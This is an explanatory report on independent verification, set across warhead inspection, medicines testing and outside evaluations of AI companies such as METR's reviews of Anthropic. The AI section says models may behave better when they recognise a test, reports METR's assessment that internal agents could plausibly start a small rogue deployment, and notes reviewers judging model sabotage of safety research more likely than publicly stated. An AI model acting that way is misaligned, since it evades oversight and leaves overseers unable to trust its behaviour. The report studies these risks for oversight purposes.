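| 5 of 10 | 50% | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A single altered unit has a one-in-ten chance of being the one in use, however many of the others the inspector destroys. To reduce that chance, the inspector has to ask for more units.

The host can use the same method to check equipment that the inspector supplies. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) suggest that the inspector provide n copies and the host destroy all but two. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies both survive. But one hidden recorder may be enough to steal a secret, and a single altered copy out of ten would survive 20 per cent of the time.

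All these figures assume the laboratory recognises an alteration when it sees one. If the host has changed all ten units in the same way, comparing them will show no difference, so the laboratory needs a trusted reference copy. Modern chips may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and a laboratory that overlooks an alteration in one chip will probably overlook it in all of them.

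Tolk notes that inspectors can't randomly select a device for the laboratory once it has measured a secret object. The device might still contain the secret, so the host won't let it leave. From then on, the inspector has to rely mainly on seals and enclosures.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. It can check an object's attributes, such as whether it contains at least a certain amount of plutonium, or compare the object's measurements with a template, which is a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

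From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to verify material from the two countries' weapons programmes without learning its secret properties. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe a system that American researchers built for the initiative. The system measured six attributes. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined it, so both sides would have had to trust a great deal of hardware. The three parties never carried out the plan.

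The United Kingdom and Norway began designing a simpler barrier together in 2007. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), they tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. The countries swapped roles, with Norway acting as a nuclear-armed host and Britain as an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. The first device could confirm the presence of cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and a later one measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Joint design lets both sides object early, but each still has to check that the finished device matches the drawings.

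Kütt and Glaser concluded that nobody had demonstrated a viable barrier after 30 years of research, mainly because neither side could trust the electronics. They built one based on the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple IIe home computer. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists and researchers have mapped its entire circuit. Its age matters even more than its simplicity, because its makers could hardly have planted a fault to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

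The device sorts gamma rays into 12 broad energy bands. For each band it calculates (M − T)²/T, where M is the object's count and T is the template's. If the sum over all 12 bands is above an agreed threshold, the object fails. Kütt and Glaser tested the device on a cobalt-60 source and on the same source with a little caesium-137 added. They made 150 measurements of each, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. Each measurement takes two or three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection.

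Old chips still need to be authenticated, because a host could put a modern counterfeit in an old case. Kütt and Glaser propose using an X-ray microscope to compare the chips with the known circuit. The cards that connect the detector to the computer are new, and both sides would have to check them separately.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

A barrier collects secret information and then has to protect it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed to avoid collecting it by using a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers first developed such proofs for computations, and some now apply them to AI models.

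The method uses glass tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn into a visible bubble, so the tubes count neutrons without any electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out a procedure along these lines:

1. The two sides agree on a total number of bubbles for each tube, say 1,000. This is the number the neutron beam would produce with no object in the way.
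2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host exposes the tubes to neutrons to give each one a head start. If a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles at some point, the host preloads the tube for that point with 700.
3. The host presents nine warheads for inspection, a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, and ten sets of preloaded tubes. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead.
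4. The host and inspector expose each warhead to the beam, with its tubes behind it. Each side monitors the beam with its own instrument.
5. They count the bubbles. If a warhead matches the reference, every tube ends up with about 1,000.

The inspector sees the same flat result that an empty room would produce. The random variation also reveals nothing, because counts that average 1,000 typically vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whether the bubbles came from one exposure or from two that add up to the same total. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles instead of 300, the tube ends up with about 1,150, far too many to be chance.

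The host could try to hide the fake by preloading 550 bubbles instead of 700, but the random assignment in step 3 makes this risky. Suppose all nine warheads are fakes, and the host brings nine sets of tubes to match them and one to match the reference. The trick works perfectly only if the inspector gives the reference its own set, which has a one-in-ten chance. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which Philippe and colleagues assume the test has a 10 per cent chance of missing. The host's total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second round with fresh tubes and a new random assignment would cut it to less than 4 per cent.

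A mismatch also leaves a pattern in the tubes that can reveal information about the objects. This may deter a host from cheating, but an honest host who preloads the tubes wrongly could reveal secrets by accident.

Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads, with a row of seven tubes behind them. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result. The test clearly detected a mirror image of the arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. The replacement of a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a deviation as large as that one about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the measurement. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would work on a warhead.

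Any template method also depends on the reference warhead being real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile on a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the problem as unsolved, since a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its warheads.

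### Recent work and the lack of a treaty

Some newer methods record a single number per measurement instead of an image. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) used 1,030 such readings, simulated with 1 per cent noise, to reconstruct the layers of simple spheres modelled loosely on warheads. They left out the encrypting foil, a sheet of secret composition that the host would add to disguise the readings, so their result doesn't show that the full method would reveal secret information. But it suggests that the two sides should limit how many readings the inspector can take.

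Kowitt and colleagues removed digital electronics from the measurement. Their barrier has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 carry the raw signal that might contain secrets. It counts neutrons that arrive during two short time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one window, while uranium barely affects the count in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. The host and inspector would still have to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables, and Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet worked out how.

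None of these barriers or zero-knowledge methods has verified a warhead under a treaty. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has attempted to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. Since New START expired, no nuclear arms control treaty has been in force under which inspectors could use these methods.

### Whether it matters who built the device

The IAEA is prepared to draw independent conclusions from equipment it shares with the operator, including devices the operator supplies, if it can detect tampering. This suggests that an inspection can be independent even if an outsider didn't build the instrument. Having an outsider build it isn't enough to ensure independence either, because under New START an inspector's own detector could be kept in the host's building between inspections.

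The builder's identity is still useful evidence. Kütt and Glaser trust the 6502 partly because its makers had no stake in a future warhead inspection, and Tolk's anonymous purchases are meant to find suppliers who don't know what the parts are for.

Supporters of the strong reading can reply that authentication costs more than it appears to. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding it to a finished design is expensive and sometimes impossible, and that the extra measures can make sharing equipment cost more than using separate equipment. The inspector may need spare units to destroy, a trusted reference copy, a laboratory that can recognise alterations, and staff to check every repair and update. The laboratory's instruments must also be independent of the host, so an inspector who accepts the host's detector still needs trustworthy tools elsewhere. Authentication may be worthwhile for a simple scale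 that stays sealed for years, but building a separate instrument may be cheaper when the device is complex and its software is updated often.

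## Testing medicines outside the manufacturer's laboratory

An official can buy a packet of tablets in a pharmacy and send it to a laboratory, where scientists measure it with equipment the manufacturer has never handled. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to take their equipment to the plant. Medicines regulators therefore avoid most of the authentication work that warhead inspectors face. However, they test only a small share of the medicines on sale and depend on the manufacturer's own measurements for the rest.

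### Who tests what

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves nearly all testing to the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Protecting Patients & Consumers from Drug Quality Risks*, a company tests its ingredients, some half-finished material and every finished batch, and may sell only batches that pass. Many tests destroy the tablet, so the company tests a sample from each batch. It also stores some of the product and tests it at intervals to show that it will last until its expiry date.

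Inspectors visit factories mainly to check the manufacturing process and the records. The FDA carried out 1,248 quality inspections in the year to September 2025, up from 972 the year before, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The agency's catalogue lists 5,953 manufacturing sites, so its inspectors reached at most about a fifth of them. With 61 inspections by partner authorities abroad included, 18 per cent of inspections ended in the worst of three grades.

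The FDA does much less testing of its own. Its report describes two recent surveys. In one, contractors checked 189 aerosol products, such as sunscreens and antiperspirants, for benzene, which causes cancer. The highest reading was 1 part per million, half the usual limit. In the other, the agency checked more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products for two toxic solvents, and all passed. Together the surveys covered about 350 products in a market of more than 140,000, and each tested for only one type of contaminant. *FDA Knows That China and India Drug Quality Is Poor* (2024), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants more testing of imports, counted 137 products that the agency sampled in 2021, 73 of them hand sanitisers.

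The FDA usually tests a product because an expert or an algorithm has flagged it. In its slides, the agency says that random testing "has not proven to be a good use of testing resources", and that no sample could represent the whole market. But the size of the market makes little difference. If the agency picked 300 products at random and none failed, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all products would fail the same test, whether the market held 10,000 products or 140,000. A better argument for the agency's approach is that one test covers only one kind of fault, and that a good batch is weak evidence about the next one. Testing suspicious products probably finds more faults per test, but it can't show how common faults are.

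### Europe's official laboratories

European governments do more testing themselves. Milne (2025), in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, counts almost 70 official medicines control laboratories in more than 40 countries. National authorities set up or appoint these public laboratories, and the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, coordinates them.

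The laboratories also test one another. In 2025, 28 of them each received a vial with four unidentified tablets and had to work out what the tablets contained. The Danish laboratory correctly named the antibiotic doxycycline and estimated the amount to within 10 per cent of the consensus, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). Some builders of AI tests do a similar check by planting known faults to see whether the tests find them.

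In 2023, the latest year with figures for the whole network, laboratories in one programme completed about 1,300 product tests on medicines that several countries had approved together. About 44 of these tests (3.4 per cent) had at least one result outside the permitted range, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*. A smaller programme, for medicines with a single licence for the whole European Union, scheduled 45 products for testing and had found one such result by the end of the year.

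Denmark's laboratory, which has 34 employees, checked 229 finished products in 2025. It found problems in 61.8 per cent of its checks, most often in the labels, followed by the paperwork. Laboratory analysis revealed no problems. This is fairly reassuring, because the laboratory chooses products using a risk score that includes complaints, sales and earlier findings.

The laboratory did not buy every sample itself, which makes its results less reassuring. For one study of the cancer drug lenalidomide, it asked six companies to send 29 finished products and 23 samples of the active ingredient. A dishonest company could respond to such a request by sending its best batch. It cannot do this when officials buy from a pharmacy or collect packets from a wholesaler, as the Danish laboratory did for the EU-wide programme.

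Regulators also learn of many faults from the companies, which must report defects in their products. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees EU-wide licences, received 553 reports of suspected defects in 2025. It confirmed 167 of them, and companies recalled batches of 11 medicines, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

### Batch release of vaccines and blood products

Vaccines and medicines made from human blood get closer attention because their batches, which come from living organisms or donors, vary more than batches of a simple chemical. European law allows, but doesn't require, each member state to have an official laboratory test every batch before it goes on sale.

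EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)* sets out the procedure for official batch release. The state tells the company that its product is subject to official release. The laboratory then receives samples of each batch, along with the company's production and test records. It reviews the records and runs the tests that the network has agreed on for that product. If the batch passes, the authority issues a certificate that all other member states requiring official release must accept. If the batch fails, the company can't sell it, and the authority informs the whole network.

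In 2023 the laboratories assessed about 11,900 batches in this way and screened about 12,460 pools of donated plasma. According to The European Files, they generally work at the same time as the manufacturer's release tests so that the extra check doesn't delay supplies.

This is the closest medicines regulation comes to a full independent check of every batch. But the laboratory tests samples taken before the batch reaches the market, so a company could try to cheat by supplying vials from a better batch. Officials can guard against this by later buying vials of the same batch from a pharmacy and comparing them with the samples.

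### One tablet through the laboratory

Suppose an official wants to check a blood-pressure tablet that should contain 100 mg of the active ingredient. The official buys several packets from the same batch in an ordinary pharmacy, without saying why. Inspectors can also take tablets from a factory, as the law in Denmark allows them to do. That lets them choose a particular batch, but the factory then knows which batch they are testing.

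The buyer notes the shop, purchase date, batch number and expiry date, and seals the packets in a numbered bag. Everyone who handles the bag signs for it, and someone records its storage temperature. Without this record, called the chain of custody, the manufacturer could blame a bad result on a hot delivery van or a swapped packet. The laboratory also sets some tablets aside in case the manufacturer disputes the result.

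The chemist then looks up the drug in a pharmacopoeia, an official collection of quality standards. The United States and Europe each have one. The drug's entry, called a monograph, sets out which tests to run, how to run them and what counts as a pass. The manufacturer can read the monograph in advance, so it can't easily complain that the laboratory invented an unfair test.

To measure how much drug the tablet contains, the chemist needs a chemical reference standard, a sample of the same drug with a known purity. European laboratories can order these from the EDQM instead of relying on the company whose tablets they are testing. The EDQM's catalogue lists more than 3,000 reference substances, according to *EDQM: Updated List of Reference Substances*. Official laboratories also help to establish the standards' values. In 2025, for example, the Danish laboratory analysed a new batch of the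 standard for ivermectin, a drug against parasites.

The chemist dissolves the tablet in a litre of liquid. If the tablet contains the full 100 mg, each millilitre will hold 0.1 mg. The chemist also makes a solution of the reference standard at exactly 0.1 mg per millilitre.

The next step is liquid chromatography. A pump pushes a tiny amount of each solution through a narrow steel tube packed with fine particles. Different substances stick to the particles to different degrees, so they leave the tube at different times. A detector at the end shines ultraviolet light through the liquid and records a peak whenever a substance absorbs some of the light. The time of the peak helps identify the substance, and its area shows how much of the substance is present.

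If the reference standard gives a peak with an area of 5,000 and the tablet gives one of 4,100, the tablet contains 4,100 ÷ 5,000, or 82 per cent, of the labelled dose (82 mg of 100 mg). Monographs often require an average between 90 and 110 per cent, and some are stricter.

One weak tablet isn't enough to fail a batch, because tablets vary. The chemist would typically grind up 20 tablets together to measure their average strength, and test 10 separately to see how much they differ. If the average is still close to 82 per cent when the test is repeated with fresh solutions, the batch has failed.

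Chemists also check how fast a tablet releases its drug. In a dissolution test, they stir tablets in liquid at body temperature and measure how much of the drug has dissolved at set times. A tablet can contain the correct dose and still fail because it releases the drug much too quickly or hardly at all.

### What the laboratory gets from the manufacturer

A new drug usually has no monograph, and only one company knows how to make it. The official laboratory has its own instruments and staff, but it generally uses the test method in the company's licence file and may also need the company's reference material. For batch release, according to Milne, manufacturers share their procedures, reference material and critical reagents (the special ingredients a test needs) with the laboratories. The laboratory checks that it can run the method properly, but it doesn't aim to repeat the company's studies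 showing that the method works.

In a Danish case from 2025, the laboratory tested two products from a manufacturer that inspectors had flagged. The finished products met their specifications, but one of the approved test methods contained a mistake. It called for too little solvent to dissolve all of the reference standard, and the company had used that amount in the studies meant to prove the method accurate. The company's quality-control laboratory had already started using more solvent without asking the authorities to approve the change.

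This kind of mistake can hide a weak dose. In the example above, suppose a fifth of the reference standard had stayed undissolved. Its peak would have been 4,000 instead of 5,000. The weak tablet, with its peak of 4,100, would then seem to contain 102.5 per cent of the labelled dose and would pass. Other laboratories following the same instructions could get the same wrong answer.

Official laboratories reduce their dependence on manufacturers by developing their own methods. According to EDQM's *Newsroom OMCL*, they began writing procedures in 2018 to detect nitrosamines, a group of impurities that includes several probable carcinogens, and have since published them. The Danish laboratory has developed a method to screen for semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, and used it to identify the drug in two products with unknown labelling. Successful drugs also eventually get public monographs,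 which set out standard tests. The Danish laboratory recently tried out four draft methods for adalimumab, an antibody used to treat arthritis, on six products from three companies.

### Ranbaxy and the invented test dates

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug companies. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, one of its managers, went through its records and found that staff had fabricated data for many products. Thakur left the company and reported the fraud to the FDA in 2005. After inspecting Ranbaxy's factories, the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's medicines in 2008. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements.

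Part of the case concerned shelf life. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it tested stored samples at intervals of several months, but its staff had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of one another.

If a tablet loses 1 per cent of its active ingredient every month, honest tests after 3, 6 and 12 months would give 97, 94 and 88 per cent, and the last result would be below a limit of 90. But an analyst could test three fresh samples on one afternoon and write three different dates on the forms. All three results would be close to 100 per cent, and the record would be false even though the chromatograph was accurate and the tablets were real.

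An outside laboratory that tested a fresh packet of Ranbaxy's drugs would probably have found nothing wrong. In February 2009 the FDA said it had no evidence that the Ranbaxy drugs on the market failed to meet their specifications. That didn't show the drugs would still meet them two years later. To check that, a laboratory would have to store the tablets itself or buy packets close to their expiry date. An insider who could see the records, and then inspectors who knew what to look for, exposed the fraud.

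### Heparin that passed the official test

Hospitals use heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, in surgery and kidney dialysis. In late 2007 and early 2008, some American patients who received it had sudden allergic-type reactions and dangerous falls in blood pressure. Most of the suspect heparin came from the company Baxter, which got its active ingredient from a plant in Changzhou, China. The FDA eventually received reports of 81 deaths with such symptoms, although it couldn't show that the heparin had caused every one.

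The heparin had passed the tests in the US pharmacopoeia. The main test of its strength measured how well it stopped sheep's blood plasma from clotting. Someone had mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. This adulterant also slows clotting, so the mixture seemed to have the right strength. In the first samples the FDA analysed, it made up 5 to 20 per cent of the active ingredient.

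Chemists found the adulterant in heparin by using techniques that the official test didn't require. One was nuclear magnetic resonance, which places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio signals of its atoms. The frequency of each signal depends on the neighbouring atoms, and the adulterated heparin produced a signal that pure heparin doesn't. Another was capillary electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to pull molecules through a thin tube. The adulterant carries more electric charge than heparin and showed up as a separate peak.

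In March 2008 the FDA published both methods so companies could screen their stocks, and in June the US pharmacopoeia added them to its official standard. Newer tests of heparin's strength measure its effect on individual clotting proteins, which makes heparin harder to imitate. In 2025 the Danish laboratory used tests of this kind, along with the old sheep plasma test, to help calibrate new reference batches.

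Nobody has proved who added the substance or whether they designed it to pass the test. But the test was public and had changed little in years, so a cheat could easily have learned what result the heparin needed. Unlike an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test, the adulterated heparin was the same in the laboratory as in the patient. Its maker only had to match the one property the laboratory measured. A second official laboratory would also have passed it if it had run another clotting test.

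### Ranitidine and the overheated test

In 2019, an independent laboratory made the opposite error and greatly overstated the amount of NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in people, in a medicine. The medicine was ranitidine, sold as Zantac, which millions of people took for heartburn. Valisure, a private American laboratory and online pharmacy, told the FDA that it had found more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA in single tablets. The FDA's acceptable limit is 96 nanograms a day.

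Valisure had used a method that the FDA had published for finding NDMA in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The sample is heated to about 130°C and the vapour is analysed. This works for valsartan, but the ranitidine molecule contains the chemical groups needed to form NDMA and breaks down when heated. The test was therefore producing much of the NDMA it measured.

The FDA told laboratories to use liquid chromatography with a mass spectrometer instead, which doesn't require that heat. The highest result in its own tests, published in November 2019, was about 860 nanograms per tablet or capsule, less than 1/3,000 of Valisure's figure but about nine times the daily limit. Many other samples contained much less, and some were within the limit.

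Valisure was right to suspect that ranitidine was unstable, although its NDMA figure was wrong. Another private laboratory, Emery Pharma, reported that NDMA built up when the tablets got warm, as they might during delivery. The FDA then confirmed that NDMA levels rose even in normal storage, and faster at higher temperatures. In April 2020 it asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market.

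The FDA settled the matter by using a different method and testing tablets that had been in storage. If it had only asked a second laboratory to repeat Valisure's heated test, it would probably have got another enormous figure, which would have seemed to confirm the first. Stopping after it had shown that the heated test was unsuitable might have left a faulty product on sale.

### The cough syrup deaths in India

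Starting in September 2025, more than 20 children in the Chhindwara district of Madhya Pradesh, in central India, died of kidney failure after taking cough syrup. Investigators suspected diethylene glycol, a sweet, poisonous industrial solvent. Manufacturers sometimes use it in place of the safe solvents glycerin and propylene glycol, either by mistake or illegally to save money. Syrups containing diethylene glycol or the related ethylene glycol had already killed children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan in 2022 and 2023.

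At first the official results seemed to conflict. On 3 October India's health ministry announced that central and state laboratories had tested nine samples and found neither solvent. At about the same time, the state of Tamil Nadu reported that a batch of the syrup Coldrif contained 48.6 per cent diethylene glycol, when the usual limit is 0.1 per cent. Tamil Nadu's officials had taken their sample from the manufacturer, Sresan Pharmaceutical, at its factory in the state. A laboratory in Madhya Pradesh later measured about 46 per cent in Coldrif.

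The laboratories' results probably differed because they tested different samples. Officials in Madhya Pradesh had collected many medicines that the children had taken, and the first nine results seem to have come from uncontaminated products or batches. The two laboratories that found the poison in Coldrif got very similar figures, so a second method would not have helped much. The ministry announced the clean results before the suspect syrup had been tested, which made an incomplete search look like good news.

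Manufacturers could have caught the poison earlier. In 2023 the FDA advised them to test every container of high-risk ingredients instead of relying on the supplier's certificate. A certificate records someone else's measurement, which may have been made on a different liquid from the one in the drum.

### Private tests of generic medicines

Outsiders have sometimes found faults that regulators missed. Joe Graedon, an American pharmacologist and radio host, encouraged a private laboratory to test a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin after listeners complained about it. The 300 mg generic, Budeprion XL, released its active ingredient four times as fast as the original in the first two hours, according to Fortune's *Are generics really the same as branded drugs* (2013).

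The FDA published a review in 2008 that defended the generic, but its only data were for the 150 mg version, as the testers complained in *FDA's investigation of generic antidepressant called inadequate*. The agency later ran its own study of the 300 mg version and found that the drug's peak level in patients' blood was only 75 per cent of the level with Wellbutrin, too low to count as equivalent. In 2012 it had the product withdrawn. A simple laboratory test had pointed to a real problem, but it took a study in people to show what the problem meant for patients.

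In 2025, ProPublica's *The FDA Often Doesn't Test Generic Drugs for Quality Concerns* reported that the FDA tests only a few dozen generics a year, although Americans fill billions of prescriptions for them. ProPublica had 11 samples of three common generics tested: bupropion (the drug in Wellbutrin), the heart medicine metoprolol and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. The samples came from readers, staff and Valisure. Laboratory workers checked some for impurities and the correct dose, and compared how fast the generic and brand-name tablets dissolved. Most samples passed, but some versions did not dissolve properly, as a ProPublica reporter explained in PBS's *Investigation raises concerns about lack of FDA quality testing for generic drugs*.

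Eleven samples are far too few to show how common such faults are. Tablets from readers also have a weaker chain of custody than tablets bought for the purpose, since a bottle may have spent months in a humid bathroom. But faulty dissolution is a real problem in at least one of the three drugs. In 2025 Ascend Laboratories recalled atorvastatin after an investigation confirmed that thirty batches had failed dissolution tests, according to a notice from the California Board of Pharmacy (2025).

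The FDA maintains that all generics it approves have the same quality, strength, purity and stability as the brand-name drugs. It also argues that a manufacturer with a well-designed process and proper release tests is best placed to check its own products, and that testing can't improve a badly made drug. That is a good reason to inspect factories, but the Ranbaxy case shows why regulators can't simply trust the release tests.

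At a conference in September 2023, FDA officials also criticised private laboratories, and some manufacturers, for not using the US pharmacopoeia's methods or comparable ones, according to Pink Sheet's *Non-Compendial Product Quality Screening Draws US FDA's Criticism*. The ranitidine test, which overheated the samples, supports their concern about unsuitable methods. But the adulterated heparin passed the pharmacopoeia's own test, and chemists detected the adulteration only by using other methods. An outside tester who wants to persuade the FDA would therefore do well to run the official method first, then confirm any surprising result with a technique that works on a different principle.

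## What outside inspectors of AI companies use, and who controls it

An AI model that outsiders question through an API stays on the company's computers, unlike tablets from a pharmacy, which belong to whoever buys them. Companies may also have stronger models that only their staff can use. An inspector who wants to examine such a model, or find out what went wrong during its training, has to negotiate with the company for almost every piece of evidence.

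### The measurement chain at an AI company

The table applies the measurement chain to a company that keeps its model weights secret.

| Part of the inspection | Link in the chain | Who usually controls it | How a dishonest company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Sample | The company | Supply a better-behaved version than the one in use |
| The computers that run the model | Instrument | The company | Add hidden instructions or filter the answers |
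| Grading tools | Instrument | The inspector, though the grader is often an AI model that the same company may have built | Train the grading model to overlook certain faults |
| Comparison data, such as the scores of earlier models | Reference standard | The company, for anything unreleased | Choose a baseline that flatters the new results |
| Internal records of training, use and incidents | Record | The company | Leave out incidents |
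| The published text | Interpretation | The inspector writes it, but the company can often cut it | Remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion |

Inspectors usually write at least some of the test questions themselves, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and publishes the terms on which companies give it access. In September, METR (2026) reported on how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied the model, the computers and most of the data, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, using ten business days of API access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR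 approved the final text. METR wasn't paid.

### Why the model stays in the building

A copy of an AI model's weights is the whole product, whereas an official who takes ten tablets from a drug factory leaves the recipe and the machines behind. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying the company and can retrain it to ignore its safety rules, and the company cannot take the copy back.

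The weights are also easier to copy than to run. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But running it at a useful speed requires holding all the weights in fast memory. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the inspector would need at least 11 chips to load the model, and many more to run thousands of tests at once. The inspector would also need the company's software to be sure of getting the same behaviour.

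An evaluator may be easier to steal from than a large AI company. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that let them run public models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR also restricts information among its own staff, using six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

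Some developers publish their models' weights, so an inspector can download a model and test it on any suitable computer. The inspector then doesn't depend on the developer for access, but the developer still holds the records of how it trained the model and what its staff noticed during training.

### Reviews of four companies and of Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents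 plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, unlike companies under some earlier agreements with METR. Each could redact its own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company did. If companies are more likely to withdraw after a bad result, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

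METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

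The August report led to a review on stricter terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

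Anthropic gave six people from the outside evaluator METR internal access similar to that of employees, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The six agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low in mid-July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

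The internal report described worrying behaviour by models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. The public version left these examples out. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing items. An outsider without access to the internal report would have had little chance of learning about these cases, even with excellent test questions.

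### Access like an employee's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a six-member METR team "employee-like access". The team works in Anthropic's offices, on hardware that Anthropic supplies, and can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

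春夏冬 describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier get only what a narrow study needs, and they need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has the same publication rights as the middle tier but much wider access.

Even the top tier excludes customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, or internal structure. Anthropic argues that evaluators also work with its competitors and might accidentally leak architectural details, and that these details rarely matter for judging risk. Staff can share them with explicit approval.

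Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had.

A company that issues a laptop can usually see which files the user opens on it. If Anthropic monitored METR's use of company hardware in this way, it could learn what METR suspected before METR had finished investigating. The IAEA guards against a similar danger by withholding a shared detector's readings until the operator has made its declaration. Evaluators could get some of the same protection by keeping their notes and analysis on their own computers, but Anthropic would then have to let confidential information leave its systems.

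### The November assessment and its missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI helps with the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. The finding therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's instruments and records.

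Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One source of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate was that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

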